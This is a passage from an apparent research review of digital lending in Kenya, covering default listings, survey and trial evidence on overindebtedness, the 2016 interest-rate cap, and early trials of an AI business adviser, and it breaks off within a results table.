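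Researchers could still measure the effect of the minimum. Banks kept the power to list borrowers, so researchers could use banks' repayment records to test whether loans of KES 900 began to do worse than loans of KES 1,100 after April 2020, having done equally well before. The best period to examine would be the year between the two suspensions. Researchers would have to check whether borrowers began choosing amounts just under KES 1,000 to avoid a listing.

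### What a listing does to someone's credit and work

Gwer and colleagues report that 69 percent of borrowers with a negative record later got a new loan, and they take this as evidence against the public's view of the system as a blacklist. The figure shows that a listing doesn't automatically bar someone from all credit, but the listing could still do harm, because some of these borrowers might have received more or cheaper loans without it.

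The same data cast doubt on that reading. Among borrowers with a positive record whom a lender had checked, only 54 percent got a loan. Taken literally, these figures would mean that defaulting improves a person's chances. The more likely explanation is that the two groups applied for different kinds of loans, or that different lenders checked them. The calculation also seems to cover only people whose records a lender had checked (about 1.5 million checks for those with a negative record), so it would miss people who stopped applying because they expected a refusal. Some of the researchers work for Creditinfo or for the association that coordinates credit reporting, and so have an interest in the system's reputation.

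No published study seems to have measured how a listing affects a Kenyan's later credit or job prospects. The 2020 rules created a good opportunity to do so. Bureaus removed people whose only bad debt was KES 950 and kept people who owed KES 1,050, and neither group could have known about the threshold when they fell behind. A study could compare the two groups' later borrowing using a regression discontinuity like the one for M-Shwari, and the pandemic would have affected both groups equally. The bureaus already hold the loan data, but measuring jobs would require a survey or a link to employers' records.

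Using a natural experiment in Sweden, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, estimated that one more year with a negative credit record reduced employment by 3 percentage points and wage earnings by $1,000. Credit fell by only a quarter as much, so a study of later borrowing alone would have missed most of the harm. The researchers also found that self-employment rose, and they found evidence that the burden fell on the most creditworthy of the past defaulters.

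*Bad Credit, No Problem*, an American study, came to a different conclusion about jobs. It found that removing bankruptcy flags from credit reports improved people's credit scores but had a precisely estimated zero effect on employment and earnings. The paper's explanation is that employers have many other ways to screen applicants, while lenders rely mainly on the credit report. The harm to jobs thus seems to depend on how employers use credit records, which can vary between countries and over time.

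The Swedish result is a reason to look for harm outside the credit market in Kenya, but the effect there is probably a different size. Many Kenyans farm, trade or do casual work, and nobody asks them for a clearance certificate. For them a listing may do little harm beyond the loss of access to bank loans, and a third of Kenya's credit came from informal sources in 2021 anyway. But young people looking for a first formal job are the group most likely to need a certificate, and before 2020 they had to pay for it.

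Another difference from Sweden is that a Kenyan with a tiny debt could often clear it quickly, if she knew about it and could afford the certificate. That should make the average harm smaller. But a debt of KES 75 is almost no evidence of whether someone will be a good employee or repay a car loan, so refusing her on that basis harms both sides. In this respect, people with mortgages who were listed for trivial debts resemble the creditworthy defaulters who were harmed most in Sweden.

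### Why the welfare studies would have missed it

Airtel listed nobody in Malawi, so there was no harm from listing to find there. The Nigerian survey came too early to detect such harm. Under Kenya's timetable, a borrower who took a 28-day loan on the day she installed the app would still have been about a month from being listed when she was surveyed. The main Tala sample excluded everyone with an unresolved default, and the app data didn't cover jobs or formal borrowing.

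The M-Shwari study had the best chance of detecting harm from default listing, because it followed customers for at least 18 months and the bank reported defaulters. But its estimates average any such harm over many people who were never listed.

A rough calculation shows how easily the survey could miss a serious cost of default listing. Approval led 24 more customers in every 100 to borrow, and about 7 percent of first loans ended in default, so the calculation assumes that approval caused 1.7 extra listings per 100 approved customers. It also assumes that each listing lowered the chance of having a job by 3 percentage points for a year, as in Sweden, and that the job paid KES 28,490 a month, the average income in Tala's sample. Each listing would then cost about KES 10,300 in expected earnings. That averages KES 174 per approved customer, which is too small to detect in a study whose margin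 of error for savings was KES 1,634. But it is about KES 720 per extra borrower, or a sixth of what they borrowed from M-Shwari in 18 months. The Swedish figure may well be too high for Kenya.

A default listing also harms borrowers in markets that the lender doesn't observe. If a bank turns someone down for a business loan because of the listing, or an employer drops her application because of it, the digital lender's records show only the debt she failed to repay. She may not know the reason. The 2020 regulations entitle a customer to a notice when a lender refuses her credit, and to a free copy of her credit report within 30 days of receiving the notice. An employer has no comparable reason to tell her, and a researcher who interviewed her about M-Shwari a year later would be unlikely to hear about the rejection.

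## Overindebtedness in Kenya and Tanzania: why surveys and trials disagree

The Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey* (2024) found that 16.6 percent of Kenyan borrowers had repaid nothing on their loans in the previous year, up from 10.7 percent in 2021. Yet the studies that compared people who had access to digital loans with similar people who didn't found no significant harm on average.

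The surveys and the causal studies conflict less than they seem to. Surveys count people who have trouble repaying. The causal studies also recorded a great deal of late payment and default, but they did not find that the loans left borrowers worse off on average. Those studies measured the effect of small loans from one lender at a time, whereas many Kenyans now borrow far more, from several lenders.

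### What counts as debt distress

Late payment is a weak sign of distress, though it's the easiest one to ask about. CGAP's *The Stories Behind Late Repayment on Digital Credit in Côte D’Ivoire* reports that 78 percent of that country's digital borrowers had ever paid a loan late, mainly because they hadn't planned for the payment or had forgotten it. In Malawi, many Kutchova borrowers paid late even though they already had the money in their accounts.

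Default is more serious. Spriggs and Kipkemboi (2024) interviewed mobile money providers for *Financial Health*, a report for GSMA, and found that the providers treat default as the only sign of overindebtedness. But a low default rate can hide people who borrow from one lender to repay another. Some analysts use the ratio of debt to income instead, but there is no agreed threshold for how high is too high. Spriggs and Kipkemboi prefer a definition based on sacrifice: people are overindebted if they constantly struggle to pay on time and repeatedly have to give up too much to do so. This definition is the closest to what matters for welfare, though it depends on what each person thinks is too much.

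Three surveys show how much the choice matters:

- FinAccess interviewers visited homes in all 47 Kenyan counties and spoke to 20,871 people, about 85 percent of the eligible households they approached. They asked about every kind of loan, including loans from friends and shopkeepers.
- For Spriggs and Kipkemboi's report, the research firm GeoPoll phoned 2,693 borrowers in five countries, more than 500 in each. It combined random dialing with its own database of contacts.
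- CGAP asked digital borrowers in Kenya and Tanzania in 2017 whether they had ever repaid late.

| Measure | Source | Kenya | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid nothing at all, past 12 months | Central Bank of Kenya, 2024 | 16.6% | not covered |
| Any late, missed or short payment, or paid nothing | Central Bank of Kenya, 2024 | 53.8% | not covered |
| Had a loan in default | Spriggs and Kipkemboi, 2024 | 46% | 28% |
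| Missed one payment on a loan | Spriggs and Kipkemboi, 2024 | 60% | 48% |
| Paid a loan late or in part | Spriggs and Kipkemboi, 2024 | 81% | 62% |
| Any of the three above | Spriggs and Kipkemboi, 2024 | 86% | 70% |
| Ever repaid a digital loan late | CGAP, 2017 | 47% | 56% |

For the same country and year, estimates of the share of borrowers in trouble range from 17 to 86 percent. Even the two default figures are far apart, partly because FinAccess counts people who paid nothing, while the phone survey counts anyone with at least one loan in default. Someone who repaid 27 loans and defaulted on two would be counted in the phone survey's figure but probably not in FinAccess's. People who own phones and answer a survey firm's calls may also borrow more than others. FinAccess is the better guide to how common serious trouble is among Kenyan borrowers.

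A measure such as "at least one late loan this year" also rises with the number of loans people take. Kenyans in the phone survey had taken an average of 29 loans in a year, most commonly airtime advances, and Tanzanians had taken 7. A borrower who pays one loan in 20 late, at random, has a 77 percent chance of paying late at least once in 29 loans and a 30 percent chance in 7. This may partly explain why Kenya looks worse than Tanzania in the 2024 survey, although CGAP had found the opposite in 2017. It doesn't explain the whole difference, because Kenyans who had trouble reported an average of six late or part-paid loans, or about one in five if they borrowed as often as everyone else.

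### More people paying nothing

The share of Kenyan borrowers with any repayment trouble fell from 56.5 to 53.8 percent between the last two FinAccess surveys because a smaller share paid late or missed a payment. Only the share who paid nothing rose. More adults were also borrowing, so the share of all adults who had borrowed and paid nothing rose from about 6.5 percent to about 10.6 percent (roughly 3 million people). The sample is much too large for that rise to be chance.

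Hard times don't explain very well why more people paid nothing on their loans. Surveys reflect the effects of a bad economy along with the effects of loans, and Spriggs and Kipkemboi found that about three in five Kenyans with unpaid loans blamed the rising cost of living. But the share of adults who reported a shock fell from 67.1 percent in 2021, during the pandemic, to 43.9 percent in 2024, and the share who had difficulty meeting everyday needs fell from 62.5 to 57.2 percent. An improving economy could explain why fewer people paid late, but not why more paid nothing. However, the share of adults who saved fell from 74.0 to 68.1 percent, so some households may have had less to fall back on when a loan came due.

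Lending apps can't account for much of the increase either. Only 2.4 percent of adults used them in 2024, about the same as in 2021. These users made up less than 4 percent of all borrowers, so even if none of them had repaid anything, they couldn't explain the full increase of 5.9 percentage points.

The Hustler Fund is a better candidate. The government launched this digital loan scheme in November 2022, between the two surveys, to help individuals and small businesses get finance. Like M-Shwari, it was designed to benefit its users and grew very quickly. By 2024 it had 8.1 million users, or 28.9 percent of adults and about 45 percent of all borrowers. It reached 35.8 percent of people in the richest fifth of households but only 18.7 percent in the poorest fifth.

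The Central Bank of Kenya doesn't break down default by lender, so the survey can't show how many of the fund's borrowers failed to repay. The fund would account for the whole increase if about 13 percent of its users paid nothing and would otherwise have repaid something or not borrowed. That rate isn't implausible, since 23 percent of borrowers in the Nigerian trial defaulted at least once. But estimating the actual rate would require the fund's repayment records, which aren't available.

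If the fund did cause most of the increase, more people weren't necessarily suffering. A borrower who doesn't repay a small government loan may be better off than before, unless the penalties for default outweigh the money. Taxpayers would then bear most of the cost, which a survey of borrowers' distress wouldn't measure.

### Cutting back on food to repay

The FinAccess finding most relevant to welfare is how people repay. The most common method was spending less on food, which 63.0 percent of women and 57.1 percent of men reported. People also drew down their savings, looked for extra work or took another loan. Because selling belongings was the least common method, at 20.7 percent of women and 23.1 percent of men, at least a fifth must have borrowed again to repay.

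It isn't clear whether interviewers asked this question of all borrowers or only those who had trouble repaying. If they asked everyone, about 60 percent of borrowers ate less to repay a loan. If they asked only those who had trouble, the figure is about a third of all borrowers. Either would be a lot of people, and many would look like good customers in a lender's records because they repaid.

But Kenyan households also cut back on food when they can't borrow. In the M-Shwari study, about 45 percent of households just below the cutoff that had suffered a shock spent less on food as a result, and about 30 percent spent less on medical care, according to Robinson and colleagues. Loan approval reduced the share cutting medical spending by 4.9 percentage points and the share cutting food spending by 4.5 points, though the effect on food was not statistically significant. FinAccess counts the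 meals people miss because they borrowed, but not the meals they would have missed without the loan.

The M-Shwari study may have the opposite problem, recording the benefit of a loan but missing the harm from repaying it. Its main question was whether a household had given up any expense in response to a shock. Suppose a woman borrows KES 500 for her son's medicine and buys less food three weeks later to repay the loan. She may well connect the missed food with the loan and say that the illness didn't make the family give up anything. Total household consumption was about the same on both sides of the cutoff, which is consistent with a loan that moves hardship from one week to another. Even then, the loan could be worth having, because a family usually can't delay buying a child's medicine but can eat more cheaply later.

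### Digital borrowers and other borrowers

GSMA's *Does digital credit lead to over-indebtedness?* reports that in all five countries surveyed, people with digital loans were more likely than other borrowers to be behind on a loan. They were also more likely to have savings and, except in Tanzania, more likely to describe themselves as financially healthy. More than 70 percent of digital borrowers in Kenya and 67 percent in Tanzania believed the loans had at least helped them with urgent needs.

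These comparisons can't show what the loans caused. People who are already behind on their debts may turn to digital credit, which would make it look harmful. Lenders also prefer customers who move a lot of money through their phones, which would make it look helpful. Digital borrowers may also take more loans and so have more chances to miss a payment. Spriggs and Kipkemboi acknowledge this, and add that their survey misses people whom lenders blacklisted soon after their first loan, who may be among those most harmed.

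It's also hard to find a suitable comparison group in Kenya. Carboni reports that 86 percent of Kenyans who took out a formal loan in 2024 borrowed from a mobile money provider. The other 14 percent probably include many people with salaries and ordinary bank loans, who differ from digital borrowers in most relevant ways.

Kirui and colleagues matched digital credit users with similar non-users in the FinAccess data. The clearest sign of harm was that people with app loans were less likely to be able to make their money last, by up to 9.8 percentage points depending on the matching method. They were also 4.3 points less likely to save for emergencies, but that result was only marginally significant and did not hold under other matching methods.

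Loans from mobile providers, such as Fuliza, were not associated with losses like these. About 16 percent of adults used them in 2021 and 2024, compared with about 2 percent for apps. Users of provider loans were 1.9 percentage points more likely than non-users to save for emergencies and about as likely to make their money last. The matched survey evidence and the causal studies therefore largely agree about loans taken through a phone company, such as M-Shwari and Kutchova, and disagree mostly about app loans.

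The app result may reflect who was still using apps. The share of adults with an app loan fell from 6.5 percent in 2019 to 1.8 percent in 2024. Kirui and colleagues link this fall to high prices, hidden fees and aggressive collection, citing *Promises and Pitfalls of Digital Credit* (2021), by Johnen, Parlasca and Mußhoff. If borrowers with other options left and those in most difficulty stayed, apps would look harmful even if they had no effect. Kirui and colleagues suggest instead that the results for apps got worse after 2019 because app lending had spread from early adopters to more vulnerable people. That is less likely, because the share of adults with an app loan fell by nearly three-quarters.

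In the same analysis, Kirui and colleagues adjusted for whether a person had defaulted before, which could hide harm. If an app loan led someone to default, the adjustment compares her with other defaulters, who are likely to be struggling too, so the estimate leaves out part of the harm.

### The verdict of the causal studies

Robinson and colleagues concluded in their review that the average effects of digital credit on welfare were "neither very positive nor very negative". No study had found statistically significant harm, and most measures of borrowers' welfare showed no significant change. One study had found a gain in resilience in Kenya and another a gain in subjective well-being in Nigeria, but nobody had yet replicated either result elsewhere. The later Tala study reported much larger gains but excluded borrowers who defaulted.

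A trial can find no average harm even when many borrowers have trouble repaying. In Malawi, borrowers repaid most Kutchova loans late or not in full, so a survey of late payment would have found widespread distress, yet access to the loans had no measurable effect on people's financial security. This is the best evidence that surveys and trials can both be correct, because the repayment trouble and the lack of average harm come from the same product.

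A loan could still make a tenth of its users much worse off without the harm showing up in any of these studies. Robinson and colleagues think it "almost certain" that the effects differ between people, and say the studies were too small to detect such differences. The main M-Shwari result, for example, had a margin of error of 5.9 percentage points. For a group a tenth of the size, such as the borrowers with the least stable incomes, the margin would be about 19 points.

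The choice of lenders also favors good results. Researchers can study only lenders that cooperate, and several of the eight studies in the review ran into trouble when a lender changed its plans or withdrew the product. The three lenders with full results were major companies. Surveys cover the whole market, including the worst lenders. Among Kenyan borrowers in the GSMA survey, 27 percent said a lender had hidden part of the price and 19 percent said a lender had harassed them. Innovations for Poverty Action therefore argues that regulators should also act on the descriptive evidence, even though the causal studies found no harm.

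### People who borrowed elsewhere

In the causal studies, many people who didn't get the loan borrowed anyway, either from the same lender later or from someone else, which makes any effect harder to detect. Approval raised M-Shwari borrowing by 24 percentage points, so if each extra borrower became 10 points more likely to fall into serious difficulty, the two groups would differ by only 2.4 points, well within the study's margin of error.

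This explanation accounts for only part of the disagreement. In Malawi, almost nobody below the cutoff could get a Kutchova loan, and no other digital credit was available. The study still found no harm, although 59 percent of the people below the cutoff had taken some other kind of loan.

More importantly, the causal studies estimate the effect of adding one source of credit to those people already have. This helps a regulator decide whether to license a new product, but it doesn't show whether Kenya's digital lenders together do net harm. That would require comparing Kenya with and without digital credit, which nobody has done. FinAccess reflects the combined effects of all lenders, but it has no counterfactual.

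### How much debt the studies added

Loan size explains more of the disagreement. The table compares the extra borrowing in each study with participants' typical spending or income. The monthly figures and percentages are calculated from the review's data and, for Nigeria, from the trial's results.

| Study | Extra borrowing | Per month | Share of monthly spending or income |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Shwari, Kenya | $42 per extra borrower over 18 months | $2.30 | about 1.3% of spending |
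| Kutchova, Malawi | $6 per extra borrower over 11 months | $0.55 | about 0.3% of spending |
| Smartphone app, Nigeria | $30 per automatically approved applicant over about 3 months | $10 | roughly 4% to 8% of income |

By contrast, loan repayments averaged 34 percent of household income among the Kenyan borrowers in the GSMA survey. That figure covers all debt, including bank loans, so digital credit accounts for only part of it. Even so, a study of loans that add 1 percent to a household's outgoings can't provide much evidence about households that spend a third of their income on debt. A Kutchova loan is unlikely to have caused a debt crisis or lifted anyone out of poverty.

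The Nigerian trial is the exception, because it added enough debt to matter and still found no harm after three months. Robinson and colleagues identify the lender as Branch, an app that also lends in Kenya, so the result is relevant to Kenyan apps. However, the survey was small and probably came too early to detect the consequences of default.

### Growing limits and several lenders

Digital lenders raise limits for people who repay, so the first few loans are a poor guide to later ones. The causal studies followed borrowers for 3 to 18 months, and the M-Shwari study covered people who borrowed much less than the average customer.

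In an East African country that he doesn't name, Alain Shema worked with a lender that randomly set the limits on airtime loans for 50,000 customers. Customers with higher limits borrowed more and defaulted more often. According to the review, doubling the limit raised the probability of default by about 14 percentage points. The review also reports that borrowers defaulted on only 2 to 3 percent of these loans, so the larger figure may count customers who defaulted at least once, or it may be a relative increase. The experiment supports the idea that higher limits lead to more default, but the loans averaged 11 cents and Shema had no data on borrowers' lives, so it doesn't show whether higher limits reduce welfare. In Nigeria, larger first loans made no clear difference to well-being.

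Borrowing from several lenders could be more dangerous than borrowing more from one, because each lender sees only part of what a person owes. Spriggs and Kipkemboi found that 86 percent of Kenyan borrowers had taken more than two loans, from more than two types of lender, in the past year. But borrowers in Kenya and the other four countries reported having had no more than two loans at once, on average. Much of the 29-loan average must therefore come from small debts that people repaid before borrowing again. The FinAccess finding that at least a fifth of people borrowed again to repay a loan is stronger evidence that some were caught in a cycle of debt.

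None of the three causal studies tested what happens when someone who already has one digital loan gets access to a second or third. Researchers could not have tested this in Malawi, and the M-Shwari customers opened their accounts in 2015, long before the Hustler Fund existed. The best-supported conclusion is that a small loan from an established lender does the average borrower little harm and perhaps some good. Researchers still do not know whether this is true for a Kenyan who spends a third of her income on debt and has borrowed from M-Shwari, Fuliza and the Hustler Fund in the same year.

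## Kenya's 2016 interest-rate cap: measuring the welfare effect of a remedy

In September 2016 Kenya capped the interest rates banks could charge, the most direct remedy for expensive loans. M-Shwari escaped the cap while its main rivals did not, and Narayanan and colleagues used this difference to estimate the cap's effect on borrowers. They conclude that the cap slightly lowered borrowers' welfare, and that a cap on every lender would have lowered it much more. They infer how much people valued loans from what those people chose to borrow, whereas the studies of M-Shwari and Kutchova looked at how borrowers' lives went.

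### A cap that depended on a label

From September 14, banks could charge at most four percentage points above the central bank's base rate, according to the Central Bank of Kenya's *Banking Circular No 4 of 2016* (2016). The base rate was 10.5 percent, so the cap was 14.5 percent a year. Banks also had to pay savers at least 70 percent of the base rate.

M-Shwari's fee of 7.5 percent a month was far above that limit. But its bank, CBA, had called the charge a facilitation fee when it applied for approval of the product, and now argued that the cap covered only interest. A CBA manager told the Daily Nation, in *M-Shwari loan charge not interest, CBA tells customers*, that M-Shwari loans carried no interest. The bank also said that 7.5 percent was below the legal limit, but this compared a monthly charge with a yearly limit.

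KCB, the bank behind the rival KCB M-Pesa loan, had also argued that mobile loans fell outside the law. It reversed its position within weeks, according to Citizen Digital's *KCB changes tune on M-Pesa loan account*. Narayanan and colleagues report that KCB's monthly rate fell from 6 percent to 1.1 percent, and Equity Bank's from as much as 9 percent to 1.1 percent. Lenders that took no deposits, such as Tala and Branch, were exempt.

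The law also banned lending above the cap "directly or indirectly", which might have covered fees. But it didn't define the loans it covered or say whether the limit applied per day, month or year. In *Oduor v Attorney General & another* (2019), the High Court of Kenya found it too vague to be valid and noted that defining the loans would have prevented arguments over mobile loans.

Rivals soon added their own fees. Business Daily's *Kenya:KCB stops three, six-month M-Pesa loans after rate cut* reports that, on top of interest, KCB charged a fee of 2.25 percent and Equity 1 percent, before tax. A one-month loan therefore cost about 3.6 percent at KCB and 2.3 percent at Equity. Both were still much cheaper than M-Shwari, but they cost two to three times the 1.2 percent that Narayanan and colleagues assume in their model.

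### What borrowers and M-Shwari did

The researchers had daily loan records for almost 10,000 M-Shwari customers and savings records for another 5,000, all of whom had opened accounts in early 2016. They compared the 46 days before the cap with the 46 days after it, using a regression discontinuity whose cutoff was a date instead of a credit score.

| Change when the cap took effect | All customers | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
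|---|---|---|---|
| Share with an M-Shwari loan on a given day (1.8% before) | +0.18 points | +0.27 points | +0.08 points (not significant) |
| Average credit limit (KES 767 before) | +KES 8 | −KES 42 | +KES 117 |

Narayanan and colleagues explain the pattern as follows. Rivals could no longer charge enough to cover the risk of lending to people with low scores, so they turned them away, and those people came to M-Shwari. Customers with high scores could now borrow more cheaply elsewhere. M-Shwari tried to keep them by raising their limits, by about KES 117 for each extra 100 points of score. (The paper's text says one point, but its regressions divide scores by 100.)

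Riskier customers also saved more, which can raise a low loan limit. The share with any M-Shwari savings on a given day rose by 2.2 percentage points among people below the cutoff and 0.9 points among those above it. The new minimum interest rate on savings took effect the same day, but it probably explains little of the increase. Raising the rate from 2 percent to 7.35 percent adds about KES 33 a year on the average balance of KES 624, which is worth much less than access to a loan in an emergency.

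The evidence that safer borrowers left for cheaper loans is weaker. The researchers had no records from KCB or Equity, and M-Shwari's lending to its highest-scoring quarter of customers rose, though by less than its lending to everyone else. Taken literally, the estimates imply that lending fell only for people scoring above about 224, when the average score was 48.

Comparing dates is also riskier than comparing credit scores, because anything else that happened in mid-September gets counted as an effect of the cap. For example, KCB's mobile lending stopped for six days soon after the law took effect, which KCB blamed on a surge in demand. Some of its customers may have switched to M-Shwari because of the stoppage and gone back later. Borrowing on M-Shwari had also dipped slightly between the signing of the law and its start, so part of the later rise may be loans that people had postponed.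 The researchers' margins of error are probably too narrow, because they allow for each customer behaving similarly from day to day but not for thousands of customers having the same busy week.

### From choices to welfare

A change in the number of loans doesn't show whether people are better off. To measure that, economists often use consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what she pays for it. If a loan is worth KES 200 to a trader and costs her KES 75, her surplus is KES 125. Researchers can't observe the KES 200 directly, so they estimate it from how people respond to prices and loan sizes.

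Narayanan and colleagues do this with a model of two lenders, M-Shwari and a single rival that stands for KCB and Equity. The benefit, or utility, that a borrower gets from lender j is

uⱼ = βmⱼ(v − iⱼ) + ξⱼ + ε

- mⱼ is the size of the loan, and iⱼ is the charge per shilling.
- v is what a borrowed shilling is worth to her.
- β is how strongly money affects her choice.
- ξⱼ is the general appeal of that lender, and ε is her personal taste.

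The estimation then takes four steps:

1. For each credit score, they calculate what share of loans came from M-Shwari, from the rival, and from everyone else, such as relatives and savings groups.
2. They find the values of v and β that best reproduce those shares, the loan sizes, and the shift that followed the rival's price cut. The estimate for v is 0.248, so a 30-day loan of KES 1,000 is worth KES 248 to the average borrower.
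3. They calculate average welfare at each score as W = ln(1 + e^u₁ + e^u₂), where the 1 stands for borrowing elsewhere.
4. They repeat the calculation for a cap that covers M-Shwari too, assuming that both lenders then charge 1.2 percent and refuse everyone with a score below zero.

| Scenario | Low scores | High scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Actual cap, M-Shwari exempt | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.97 |
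| Cap on both lenders | 0.00 | 1.30 | 0.62 |

The units have no natural meaning, but β implies that one unit is worth roughly KES 1,000. The actual cap therefore cost the average borrower the equivalent of about KES 30, and the wider cap would have cost about KES 380.

People with high credit scores do best when the cap covers both lenders. The only argument against the wider cap is therefore that people with low scores would lose both lenders. The model sets the value of borrowing elsewhere at zero, so their welfare is zero by assumption, even though they could still borrow from relatives, savings groups and app lenders.

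### How much the average depends on the setup

The average counts every credit score equally, however many people have it, and a little over half of its weight falls on low scores. In the bank's loan records, 78 percent of customers had scores above the cutoff. If the table's figures held for all of them, weighting each score by its number of customers would give averages of about 1.09 before the cap, 1.08 under the actual cap and 1.02 under the wider one. The wider cap would still be the worst, but its loss would shrink from 38 percent to about 6 percent.

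However, the figures may not hold for all high-score borrowers. The loan shares come from the earlier M-Shwari survey, which covered only scores from −9 to 10, so the model's "high-score" borrowers are people just above the cutoff and exclude the safest customers.

The wider cap could also have turned out worse than the model predicts. CBA warned that it might close M-Shwari if it had to cut its fee to 1.2 percent, according to The Standard's *Bank's mobile phone loans drop since new interest rate took effect*. By the model's arithmetic, losing M-Shwari would leave high-score borrowers at roughly 0.2 and the average at about 0.1. CBA had an obvious reason to give this warning, but cutting the fee from 7.5 to 1.2 percent would have ended most of its income from the loans.

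Banks would probably have found ways around a wider cap, though, as they did with the real one. Equity added a 5 percent processing fee in late 2017, according to The EastAfrican's *Equitel loans to attract new 5pc processing fee* (2018). By August 2019, KCB was charging about 7 percent a month, nearly as much as M-Shwari, as Nairobi News reported in *KCB M-Pesa loan interest rate goes up*. Such fees could have let lenders keep some of the riskier borrowers. The study covers only the first 46 days, when the price gap was widest.

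There is better evidence that banks cut lending to small borrowers in general. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Key Highlights on the Impact of Interest Rate Caps* (2018) reports that the number of loan accounts fell after the cap, while the average loan grew by 36.7 percent between October 2016 and June 2017. The central bank opposed the law, which it thought undermined its independence, but its opposition is less likely to have biased simple counts and averages like these.

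### When a choice is a mistake

In this model, the share of loans that come from elsewhere is 1 ÷ (1 + e^u₁ + e^u₂), so the welfare measure W is minus the logarithm of that share. Before the cap, 57 percent of loans to low-score borrowers came from M-Shwari or its rival, and 43 percent came from elsewhere. Minus the logarithm of 0.43 is 0.84, close to the 0.86 in the table, which differs slightly because the researchers average over scores. Measured welfare goes up whenever people take a larger share of their loans from these two lenders, whatever happens to the borrowers afterwards.

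That is reasonable if borrowers know what the loan will cost them. If they underestimate the cost, the model overstates their benefit. On a KES 1,000 loan from M-Shwari, the average borrower expects to gain KES 248 − 75 = KES 173, leaving aside any preference for one lender over another. Her actual gain is KES 173 minus any costs she did not foresee. An unforeseen second M-Shwari fee, about KES 81, would reduce that gain but not eliminate it.

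Default listings might cancel out the gain from M-Shwari's extra loans. If listings reduce employment in Kenya at the rate found in Sweden, which may be too high, the extra borrowers would lose an average of a sixth of what they borrowed. The estimated gain is 17 percent of what they borrowed, so almost nothing would remain if borrowers foresaw none of this loss. Most borrowers probably expect some penalty, which would leave part of the gain. But v, the value of a loan as a share of the amount borrowed, is also uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.46, and at the bottom of that range a loan at 7.5 percent loses the borrower money even if nothing goes wrong. The model rules this out by assuming that every loan is worth more than it costs.

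If borrowers were wrong about prices, the result would be biased for or against the cap, depending on which price they had wrong. If many M-Shwari customers stayed because they hadn't heard that KCB's loans were now cheaper, the model would underestimate how much they cared about price, and so undervalue the savings from a cap. *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) found that 76 percent of mobile loan users had only ever used one mobile lender, and that people chose a lender mainly for ease of access.

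### Evidence on whether borrowers judge well

The strongest evidence that borrowers' choices can mislead about what benefits them comes from pawnshops in Mexico City. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) randomly gave about 4,500 customers either the usual flexible loan, a loan with three monthly payments and a small late fee, or a choice between the two. On average, borrowers put their chance of repaying at 92 percent, yet 44 percent of loans ended in default. The monthly payments cut the cost of borrowing by 19 percent on average, but only 11 percent of those given a choice picked them.

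Measured by consumer surplus, a rule requiring monthly payments would be a loss for the 89 percent of pawn borrowers who preferred the flexible loan. In the trial, however, required payments saved them an average of 192 pesos each. Impatience alone would explain their preference only if they had implausible discount rates of over 1,000 percent. But a pawn borrower who defaults loses gold worth more than the loan, while an M-Shwari borrower who defaults keeps the money, so the same overconfidence costs the M-Shwari borrower less.

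In Kenya, Blackmon and colleagues found that 35 percent of loan users regretted taking on debt and 48 percent had cut spending on food to repay. Only 46 percent of digital finance users often or always learned the price before a transaction. The interviewers approached 1,000 people at markets in two cities and two rural counties, so the percentages don't represent the whole country. Regret is an imperfect sign of harm, since someone can regret a debt that paid for medicine.

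M-Shwari customers probably knew less about prices during Narayanan and colleagues' study period than they did later. In late October 2016, Techweez (2016) reported that the competition authority was making lenders show the cost of a loan before a customer accepts it. CGAP's *Kenya's Rules on Mobile Money Price Transparency Are Paying Off* describes surveys from November 2016 and November 2017, between which M-Shwari borrowers became better at stating what their loans cost.

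People who don't know a loan's price can also borrow too little. Many of the Kenyans in CGAP's first survey thought sending money by M-PESA cost more than it did, and Malawians who learned Kutchova's basic fee borrowed more. If people overestimate the price of a loan, some who would gain from borrowing never do, and consumer surplus understates what the service could do for them.

Some borrowers also predict their own borrowing fairly well, and others, like the Nigerian applicants, overestimate it. In a study that DiTraglia and colleagues discuss, American payday borrowers underestimated their future borrowing by only 4 percentage points. In the study's model, banning the loans or tightening limits on their size was unlikely to help these borrowers.

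The original M-Shwari study provides direct evidence on the group that matters most, people near the cutoff. It covered the same band of scores as the model and didn't rely on borrowers' judgment. It found a modest, imprecisely estimated benefit, which supports the view that these people lose something when lenders shut them out.

The cap made a more direct test possible. KCB tightened its lending rules in September 2016, so a survey could have compared people the new rules narrowly excluded with people who narrowly kept their access. KCB held the scores needed to identify both groups.

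## AI assistants tested in Kenya: a business adviser and a clinic tool

Credit algorithms decide who gets a loan, while a newer kind of service gives advice and leaves the decision to a person. Researchers in Kenya have tested two of these services by giving access at random: a business adviser on WhatsApp and a tool that checks the work of clinicians in Nairobi. Both were designed to help people and ran on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary language. The adviser had no clear effect on average, but stronger businesses seem to have gained and weaker ones to have lost. Clinicians who had the clinic tool made fewer errors, but a randomized trial found no clear evidence that their patients did better.

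### An adviser on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested the adviser with 640 small business owners. They recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements that didn't mention AI, and surveyed them three times between June and August 2023 before offering them anything. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

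The researchers then gave 322 of the owners a WhatsApp number connected to OpenAI's GPT-4. The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to hear more about one of them. The researchers had instructed it to avoid costly ideas and warned users that its advice could be wrong. The other 318 owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, which served as a placebo because people rarely read such guides. Because both groups had received something meant to help, it was less likely that one would report better profits just to please the researchers.

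The main outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit, measured in four surveys over the next two months. Ninety-seven percent of owners answered all four. About two weeks before the first survey, the researchers registered a plan to compare effects by earlier business performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT.

| Owners | Effect on the index (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
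|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | none detected |
| Below-median performance before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Above-median performance before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |

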